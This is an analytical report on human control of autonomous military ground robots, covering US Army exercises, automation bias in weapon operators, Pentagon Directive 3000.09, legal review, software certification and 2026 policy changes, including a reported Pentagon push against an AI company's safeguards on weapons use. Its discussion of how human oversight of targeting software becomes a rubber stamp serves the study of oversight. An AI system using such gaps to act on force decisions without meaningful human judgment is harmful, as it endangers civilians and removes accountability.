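### A human watching

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), which Sparrow helped to found, would never allow a machine to engage human targets autonomously. If a system may respond automatically to other threats, it should wait for a human decision for as long as safety permits.

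For this to work, the robot has to ask permission before every attack. If it asked only when it was unsure, it would never ask about a surrendering man whom it had confidently classified as an enemy fighter. Sparrow objects mainly on military grounds, because such a robot cannot attack when it has lost its link or when events move too fast for a person to decide well. Those situations are two of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon. Waiting may be less risky with a cheap ground robot than with a crewed vehicle, because a false surrender may destroy only the robot. But soldiers who come to collect the prisoners still face the usual risk.

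Human control does not guarantee that soldiers who are surrendering or wounded will be spared. A commentary by SOFREP, an American military news site, describes videos in which drones drop grenades on unarmed, wounded men as they crawl. The operators had cameras, so better recognition software might not have saved these men. Human control does at least make it possible to hold someone accountable. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, explains that operators may be responsible for unlawful attacks on people who are surrendering or wounded. Commanders may also be responsible if they ordered the attacks or failed to act when they should have known of them.

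The operator also needs a suitable view and enough time. In June 2025, the crew could read the sign because a drone was hovering above the dugout, but they could not have seen a wounded man inside. The link may fail after soldiers have left cover and are walking towards the robot. If the gun then returns to firing automatically at anyone who moves in its sector, it may kill people whose surrender the operator has already accepted.

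## American exercises at Fort Hood and Fort Knox: robots that move themselves while humans order the fire

In recent American exercises, robots have driven themselves and looked for targets while soldiers decided whether to fire. The Army tested robots with explosive charges at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025 and at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026, DARPA added a simulated rocket and a search for enemy forces. A person still decided whether to fire at Fort Knox, but relied on the machines to see nearly everything.

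### Clearing a lane at Fort Hood

Breaching means opening a lane through mines, wire and ditches so that other forces can pass. The enemy usually watches these obstacles and covers them with fire, and engineers have to go first. *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026) reports that James Chubb, a combat engineer at Fort Hood, put his "life expectancy rate" in a breach at about 8%, apparently meaning his chance of survival. This is one soldier's estimate, but it helps explain why engineers want robots for the job.

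Chubb's unit, the 36th Engineer Brigade, paired RACER's 12-ton tracked vehicle with a trailer-mounted M58 line charge. A rocket pulls a 350-foot (107 m) line of explosive across the minefield. The explosion clears a lane about 100 m long and wide enough for a vehicle, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to test new Racer robot breacher* (2025).

Rehearsals began on 1 October. RACER's heavy vehicle had never towed a trailer, so engineers adjusted its controls to stop it from tipping the trailer over, as Roaten reports in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. Contractors took about an hour to teach soldiers the basics. The soldiers could give the vehicle waypoints to drive between or steer it with an Xbox-style controller. Corporal Lameka Bird, who also drives the Army's crewed breaching vehicle, compared it to a video game.

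The brigade held the main demonstration on 30 October, according to *Machine Assisted Rugged Soldier* (Villalobos, 2025). A supply drone laid smoke to hide the breach. *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025) describes the vehicle as "semi-autonomous" and its job as carrying the charge over rugged ground to the firing point.

The accounts are less clear about who fired the charge. Before the event, Army Recognition predicted that the vehicle would tow and deploy the charge autonomously, and DARPA later credited the vehicle with clearing the mines in a photo caption. Neither is good evidence that software decided when to fire. The accounts support autonomous delivery, but a soldier most likely gave the firing command. The vehicle also did not have to find a target, because the engineers already knew about the obstacle they were breaching.

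Even here, driving and force are hard to separate, because the rocket flies roughly where the trailer points and the vehicle aims the charge by how it parks. If the trailer is 3 degrees off, the far end of a 107 m line lands more than 5 m to one side, which is more than the width of a tank. A soldier who fires from a distant screen is also approving how the software parked the vehicle, and needs a way to check it.

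In later training, the engineers still used both kinds of control. Chubb told Connery that he usually gave the vehicle a GPS point and it drove itself there, but that he could take over where the ground was too narrow or difficult. He controlled it from inside an armoured vehicle. The brigade's commander, Colonel Justin Pritchard, said the harder problems were connecting the robots to the unit's planning systems, maintaining them and replacing those the enemy destroys.

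DARPA had set its teams a goal of about one human intervention per 10 km at an average speed of around 29 km/h, according to Army Recognition. At that rate, a robot sent 15 km into enemy territory would need help once or twice on the way, possibly while it had no link to its operator.

### Pickup trucks at Fort Bragg

From 17 to 28 August 2026, the 20th Engineer Brigade tried a cheaper approach in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0, using Ford F-250 pickup trucks with self-driving equipment. Soldiers drew digital routes and sent the trucks along them to carry out the breach (Allums, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, 2026). One truck positioned a line charge filled with explosive slurry. Elsewhere on the range, a crew used software to look for hidden mines in aerial images (Axios, *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era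 of warfare"*, 2026).

Another F-250 carried Edda, a turret with a 12-gauge gun for shooting down drones. It tracked them by sound and sight and shot down two targets while Axios was there. Allums calls its weapon "human-authorized" but also quotes an officer who describes the counter-drone systems as autonomous. Both descriptions can be accurate if the turret finds and follows the drone by itself and a soldier permits the shot.

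A soldier may give that permission with little deliberation, because the truck locked onto drones and shot them down within seconds. In that time, the soldier can confirm that the target is a small drone and that no friendly aircraft is nearby, but could rarely establish whether a person beside a farmhouse is a combatant and whether they are trying to surrender.

In spring 2026, an infantry brigade of the 101st Airborne Division also rehearsed a breach at Fort Polk, Louisiana, sending ground robots and drones against a simulated enemy's defences while its soldiers waited behind, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told DefenseScoop that he wanted robots in front of his riflemen to "defeat or disrupt the enemy in depth", but did not want the brigade to become completely dependent on them.

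### Fort Knox, 15 October 2026

In DARPA's Fort Knox experiment, the robots also had to look for the enemy. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command, the American headquarters for Europe, had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of its troops and find enemy forces. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, published by Tom's Hardware, attributes the request to European allies, probably a misreading of the command's name. DARPA chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain resembles parts of Europe.

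The experiment used four vehicles from the RACER programme, carrying sensors, weapons and other equipment. The published accounts, which draw on DARPA's blog post and its technical adviser Jason Gregory, give this sequence:

1. An operator received satellite images showing a simulated threat and sent the robots to investigate.
2. One vehicle climbed a hill, scanning the ground, while the other three waited.
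3. About halfway up, the lead vehicle detected a possible target, stopped by itself and waited for instructions.
4. Two of the other vehicles moved up in support.
5. On the operator's order, a simulated rocket struck a target about 300 yards (270 m) away.

Campbell and Slayton describe a simulated rocket strike, but also write that the operator could decide to launch an explosive drone. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), the lead vehicle carried a drone that could inspect a target or deliver munitions, but the operator used the simulated rocket. A photo caption in Campbell and Slayton's article calls the event a live-fire exercise, but both detailed accounts call the rocket simulated, so the experiment does not show that the robots can hit a target with a real one.

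Gregory told reporters that the robots did all the moving and detecting themselves but would not fire until a human ordered it, according to 商傳媒. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that needs this order to fire is not an autonomous weapon system.

The three exercises divided the work as follows:

| Task | Fort Hood | Fort Bragg | Fort Knox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Soldiers | Soldiers | Operator, using satellite images |
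| Driving | Vehicle between waypoints, or soldier with a controller | Trucks, on routes soldiers had drawn | Vehicles |
| Finding the target | Engineers already knew the obstacle | Turret found drones; software looked for mines | Lead vehicle |
| Ordering fire | Probably a soldier | Soldier authorised the turret's shots | Operator |

### What the robot settles before the human decides

At Fort Knox, the operator made the last decision, but software had already chosen the path up the hill, the place to stop and the object to report. These choices determined what the operator could see.

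Suppose the lead vehicle's camera has a field of view 10 degrees wide and points straight at the target. At 270 m, the picture covers

2 × 270 × tan 5° ≈ 47 m

from side to side. A family sheltering 30 m to the left of the target is outside the picture. The operator could find them by turning the camera, sending up the drone or moving another vehicle, but would need some reason to look. A route a little farther along the slope might have shown both the target and the family, or hidden both. Driving software normally chooses between such routes by their safety and speed, since its cost map contains nothing about civilians whom it has yet to detect.

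Like Arkin's governor, an operator's approval guards better against false detections than against missed ones. If the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the operator can see the tractor in the picture and refuse to fire. But if the software fails to detect a person beside a real armoured vehicle, the operator receives a report that correctly identifies the vehicle and omits the person.

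The satellite cue can give the operator false confidence. The robot goes where the satellite image showed a target, so its report is not fully independent confirmation, and its camera may make the same mistake as the satellite, such as taking a decoy or a farm machine for a weapon. The image may also be old. If the target was a truck that drove away after the satellite passed, the only vehicle left in the area could be a similar civilian truck.

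A robot's movement can create grounds for using force. If a robot approaches an armed group, the group may shoot at it, and an attack on American equipment can count as a hostile act. The operator must then respond to a confrontation that the software's choice of route helped to cause. Commanders could reduce this risk by giving the software areas to avoid and a minimum distance to keep from people, but these limits would make the robot scout less aggressively.

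The separation is still useful despite these objections. Requiring a human order prevents a false detection from leading to an attack without anyone noticing, and the operator at Fort Knox had time to look because the lead vehicle stopped. The robot could also wait on the hill with less at stake than a human scout. But the order gives less protection if the operator usually accepts the machine's report without examining the evidence.

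The single success at Fort Knox shows that the operator could order a strike after a detection, but not how often the operator would have rejected a false detection. To measure that, DARPA could mix real targets with decoys, civilian vehicles and surrendering soldiers, then count how often operators approved a strike on each. DARPA plans another test in December to collect soldiers' feedback, according to 商傳媒.

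### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking other evidence. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the computer did not report it, as an operator at Fort Knox would by overlooking the family outside the picture. In an error of commission, a person follows the computer's advice although better evidence contradicts it, as the operator would by approving an attack on the tractor.

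In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit while doing other tasks. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it more than half the time.

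The students were not trained pilots and no lives were at stake, so these percentages do not predict soldiers' errors. The comparison is still worrying for anyone who relies on human approval, because both groups had the same gauges but the group with the aid looked at them less.

#### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot air-defence missile crews faced a similar problem during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the Tornado's "friend or foe" signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. On 2 April, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic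 missile.

A 2005 Defense Science Board report found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers had expected. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 for every missile engaged. The board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

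As the share of real missiles fell, the crews needed to doubt each alarm more, but their training had taught them to trust the alarms. The same arithmetic makes a target recogniser unreliable in a town full of civilians.

Besides automation bias, the board blamed poor identification signals and weak communication between Patriot units and the rest of the air-defence network. Even a sceptical crew might have fired at the Tornado, because it had little other information and only a minute to use it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put more weight on the human role. He argued that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the critical moment, and that the Army had trained crews in routine drills instead of giving them the expertise to question the system.

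Distrusting the computer can be just as deadly. In the USS Vincennes case that Arkin cites, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending as if to attack. Telling operators to trust software less would therefore replace some errors with others, so they need to know when the software is likely to be wrong.

#### An experiment in nine countries

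Horowitz and Kahn tested how that knowledge affects people's decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so, and measured how much participants knew about AI.

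People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected people's decisions.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, without military training or responsibility for a real attack, so the comparison between them is more useful than any single rate of agreement. It suggests that a short introduction may be a poor safeguard. The hour of instruction at Fort Hood was enough for operating the interface, but an operator who approves targets would also need practice with the software's typical mistakes, such as making false detections in poor light or marking farm machinery as a target.

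### Making approval more than a formality

A second person beside the operator may not catch the computer's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed events the computer failed to report, and followed its wrong advice, just as often as people working alone. Two people looking at the same computer's output may both assume that it is right. A second reviewer might help more by using a different source, such as a drone's video, and answering before hearing the first reviewer's opinion.

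In the same experiment, participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but still missed just as many events that the computer did not report. Similar training could therefore reduce a robot operator's attacks on tractors without making the operator any more likely to search for people outside the picture. A separate step could help with that, such as a required sweep of the surroundings with the camera or drone before the fire button becomes available.

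Holding people accountable worked better. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. An army could apply this by recording what the operator saw and reviewing approvals whether or not they caused harm. It would have to review refusals too, or operators might protect themselves by refusing everything and leave nearby soldiers without support.

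The interface can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the computer's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and an operator under fire would have a stronger reason to dislike a delay.

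At Fort Knox, an operator could have looked at an unmarked picture and recorded what it showed before the software displayed its label. The delay adds little risk when the target is a parked vehicle and the robot is behind a hill. This step is much less practical against an incoming drone, which is one reason to use different approval procedures for drones and people.

Commanders also need to check whether operators are still paying attention. Suppose that 98 of every 100 targets the robots report are lawful. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time, so the overall record will look excellent. A careful operator would do better only on the two unlawful targets. Real weapons are also rare in airport luggage, so software inserts images of weapons into some X-ray pictures to test the screeners. An army could insert false targets during training. In combat,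 it would have to guarantee that a test image could never lead to a real shot.

The operator's workload limits how well all these measures work. If four robots each report a target every two minutes, their operator has an average of 30 seconds per target, minus any time spent helping a stuck vehicle. A unit that adds robots without adding operators has less time for each approval, even if the rule requiring approval stays the same. The Pentagon's plans to buy more robots therefore affect the quality of human control as well as the Army's strength.

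### What the Pentagon is buying

The Army's current purchases are mostly prototypes. In August 2025 it awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI contracts totaling about $15.5 million to make existing Infantry Support Vehicles drive themselves, with demonstrations due in May 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. According to DARPA, Overland AI grew out of the University of Washington's RACER research, and Field AI, another new company, grew out of JPL's.

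In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build robotic breaching prototypes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that the prototypes must work while the enemy is watching and shooting, with the operator out of sight, and that the Army plans to assess them in early 2027. In October the Army announced a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance, breaching and "autonomous fires".

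The wider military is looking for less specialised robots too. The Pentagon planned a demonstration called GroundBreaker 1 for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, and companies that did well could then compete for prototype contracts. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) lists the missions the robots were wanted for, including reconnaissance, carrying supplies, bomb disposal, guarding perimeters and evacuating casualties. The Pentagon also wanted robots that could avoid obstacles by themselves, cross all kinds of terrain and connect to its command networks. It intends to add ground robots to an online marketplace where military units can already find drones.

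Ukrainian units buy large numbers of simple robots, some for less than $30,000, and accept that the enemy will destroy many of them. Croxton (2026) observes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American models are more complicated than these.

Extra sensors and computers make a robot less dependent on its operator, but they also make each loss more expensive. A commander who has only a few such robots may hesitate to send one up a hill to see who is there.

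Project Sandhills tries to combine the two approaches by adding self-driving equipment to ordinary pickups. Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, told Allums that the Army could risk, replace and quickly improve such systems instead of relying only on expensive crewed vehicles. A pickup cannot follow a tracked vehicle everywhere, so the cheaper systems may be less mobile.

Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers whose analysis Oliverio summarises, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough robots doing enough different jobs. American units are still experimenting with the mix. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army held a live-fire demonstration there in November 2026 with ground robots, coordinated drone strikes and existing missile systems. A brigade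 that combines these systems on that scale will have to decide how many targets one person may approve in an hour, and what happens to the targets still waiting when that person falls behind.

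## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with little human help. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an order to the department's own staff and forces, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

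Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials with reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions turned a vague process into one that developers could follow, without imposing major new limits.

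### Who selects the target

The directive covers armed robots but not unarmed ones, so it does not apply to a supply robot that drives itself to the front. It also excludes mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It classifies the remaining weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
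- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

A summary FAS published at the time shows that the 2012 version referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so software still cannot count as the operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and choose when to fire. For example, a robot is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a machine-gun crew on a screen and the robot waits for a clear shot before firing.

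The operator may also select a discrete group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. By this test, the Ukrainian turret that can engage infantry moving inside a wood is semi-autonomous only if the operator has chosen a particular squad, not just the wood.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each shot. Officials who review a weapon check that people can exercise judgment in planning and using it. A commander might therefore satisfy the rule hours before any shot, by choosing which sector a robot guards, when it is active and what kinds of target it may attack.

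The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has to cover very different weapons. A person has no time to approve each shot from a gun that intercepts incoming shells, but often has time when a robot is watching a village crossroads. The directive gives no test of what is appropriate, so two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same robot, and an outsider would have little basis for showing that either was wrong.

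The directive requires that operators be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, it must stop or request further instructions. A ground robot without satellite positioning can stay within that area only if its position estimate has not drifted too far.

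The directive also requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming, decoys, human error and software faults. It defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but gives no figure for those levels.

### The senior review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

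Before development, they verify that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits the effects of failures. They also check the plans for testing. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that operators are trained, that unwanted behaviour can be corrected quickly, and that the weapon will be monitored in use.

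The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
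- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or an equivalent milestone. The Army could therefore build a prototype that selects its own targets and test it on a firing range before the three officials considered it.

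The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites the Congressional Research Service's 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and reports that in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still disclosing little about how it applies the directive. Developers may rarely have proposed a weapon that needs review, or the Pentagon may keep the reviews secret.

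### One robot in three settings

Suppose the Army has a tracked robot with a machine gun, cameras and software that can drive across country. Whether it needs senior review depends on how the Army intends to use the gun:

| Use of the gun | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives itself, and a human selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The robot defends itself against drones, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
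| The robot defends itself against soldiers, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The robot selects and attacks targets alone | Autonomous | Yes |

#### A human fires

The robots at Fort Knox would need no senior review if the Army fielded them as DARPA used them there, because the operator selected the target. The review requirement doesn't depend on how much of the driving is autonomous, or on whether the operator studied the picture or simply accepted the software's report.

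A weapon loses the exemption if engineers add an autonomous mode, even one the Army expects operators to use rarely. Commanders in the field may not modify an exempt weapon to work autonomously, or use it that way, without prior approval or another exemption.

#### The robot defends itself

A robot that shoots down attacking drones under supervision is exempt from the review because its targets are equipment and it is defending an uncrewed vehicle. A robot designed to fire by itself at a soldier running towards it with an explosive charge needs the review because the target is a person. The directive does not require the targeted equipment to be uncrewed, so the exemption may also cover a robot that fires at an approaching armoured vehicle with people inside, though the law of war would still apply.

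A supervising operator has to be able to stop the gun quickly enough to limit the harm from a mistake. If the operator takes a second and a half to notice the mistake and the link adds half a second, a gun that fires ten rounds a second will have fired 20 rounds before it stops. If the link fails, the operator cannot stop the gun at all. A gun that locks when the link fails avoids this problem, but it leaves the robot defenceless in places where jamming and attack are both likely.

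#### The robot selects and attacks alone

Under the directive, a robot that searches for targets without an operator needs approval before development and again before fielding. It needs both approvals even if it attacks only vehicles, because it is not defending anything. A robot that shoots only at attacking drones also needs them if its operator has no way to stop it.

The three officials would have to decide whether a commander who sent the robot out in the morning had exercised enough judgment over a shot it fired that afternoon. They would also have to weigh the risks to anyone the robot might meet, including civilians, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender. The directive allows them to approve such a robot if they are satisfied on both points.

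### Legal review

Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* requires states to begin the legal review of a new weapon when they study or develop it, so lawyers can find a problem before the army buys the weapon in large numbers. The treaty does not require states to publish their conclusions or to let anyone else check them.

The United States never ratified the treaty, but the directive requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding, both in coordination with the department's general counsel. Weapons exempt from the senior review still need a legal one, so lawyers would have to review the robot in all three settings.

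To review a rifle, the lawyers can mostly examine the weapon itself. They would ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, which Article 35 prohibits, and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular military target, as Article 51 requires. The soldier who fires it is responsible for distinguishing a combatant from a farmer. If software selects the target, the lawyers must also consider how well the software distinguishes them, so they need test results as well as a description of the gun.

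Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful will often depend on where it is used. A robot that attacks anything shaped like a tank might be lawful in an empty desert, but not beside a museum with old tanks outside. Lawyers could approve it only for certain areas and targets, and commanders would then need to include those limits in their rules of engagement.

### Why changing software is hard to certify

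The town example in the discussion of the ethical governor required software that wrongly flagged no more than about one civilian in 1,000. Testers can calculate how many trials it takes to show this. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes about n civilians is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Software with an error rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes about 3,000 civilians. If it makes none in a test of that size, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total for the same confidence.

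This result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 180,000 trials. Testers can reduce the number by assuming that results carry over from one landscape to another, but off-road driving software that worked in one landscape has often failed in another.

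The result also applies only to the version the testers examined. DARPA reports that RACER's teams can retrain a driving model for new terrain in a day, and *SALON* adjusted its predictions within seconds while the vehicle was moving. A robot that learns continuously has no fixed version to certify. Testers would instead have to show that it would stay safe whatever it learned within set limits.

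The directive requires testers to confirm that developers can use new data to reprogram a system quickly and correct unwanted behaviour. Further testing must then show that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive recommends automated tools such as simulation, which can run thousands of trials overnight, though the accuracy of the results depends on how realistically the simulation models people, plants and weather.

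An army could freeze the software that recognises targets and let only the driving software learn. This would make certification easier, but changes in driving can still affect recognition. If the driving software learns to keep closer to hedges, the camera will film people from different angles and more often behind leaves, and the frozen recogniser may then make more mistakes. Replaying old recordings would not reveal the problem, because they show only the views the robot had under the old driving software.

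A modified autonomous weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving a robot from the Mojave Desert to a European forest would probably require one. Small updates are harder to judge. If each of ten updates raises the rate of false alarms by 10%, none may look substantial, but the final rate is 2.6 times the original. The directive requires officials to compare a modified weapon with the version they approved, so they should catch this if someone keeps testing against that version and not just the previous one.

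### The order to rewrite the directive

President Donald Trump ordered changes to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

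The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for updating it. The Pentagon may have changed its rules without announcing it. The memorandum does not require the department to publish the update, and it orders a classified annex on sensitive issues.

The memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should loosen or tighten the review. It says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment".

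Analysts disagree about how much of the directive's terminology needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The current definitions focus on the moment when someone or something selects the target. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. At Fort Knox, the weapon's review could then also cover the satellite cue and the robots' choice of route.

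The Pentagon's own rules have also become more important because the department wants to remove restrictions its suppliers impose. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a new policy requires companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Without suppliers' restrictions, the limits on using a model in weapons would come mainly from the law and the department's own policy.

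### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put much of the directive into law. It included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order. The Arms Control Association reports that most of this text came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

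The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds more specific requirements. Weapon systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene in or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
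- comply with international law, rules of engagement and department policy.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a ground robot, this could include cases where the software marked a farmer as a fighter and the operator refused to fire. An army could easily forget such cases because they cause no harm, but recording them would help show how often human approval prevents a mistake. The selection records would also help investigators find out whether a wrongful attack began with the sensor, the software or the operator.

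The rules on supervision and intervention would matter most for a robot that selects and attacks targets on its own. The phrase "allow for supervision" could mean that operators must be able to supervise the robot throughout a mission, in which case it could not lawfully keep searching for targets to attack after losing its link. It could also mean only that designers must include controls, in which case the robot might be allowed to continue without a link as long as those controls worked when it was in contact.

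Writing the rules into law would make them harder to change, because a deputy secretary can rewrite the directive but removing a statutory requirement would take another act of Congress. The rules would still depend on people to enforce them. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

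The committee's draft could become law only if both houses of Congress passed a final bill and the president signed it. The draft also proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cites a Pentagon memo of 30 November that still described legislation for such a command as uncertain. This suggests that the defence bill had not become law by then, but does not show whether the rules on autonomous weapons had survived negotiations.

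### Ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. It asked ten officials about ten projects, whose tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these results:

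| Answer | Officials |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |

The tenets are six guidelines from a 2021 memo. They stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said the department expected staff to follow them but that they were not binding rules. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

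The survey covered only about 3% of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12% to 74%. Each answer also came from one official describing their own project. Identifying a risk may be a sign of careful testing, and a project may have monitoring plans that its official did not know about. NPR does not report how many of the projects were autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, so the survey does not show that anyone violated the directive.

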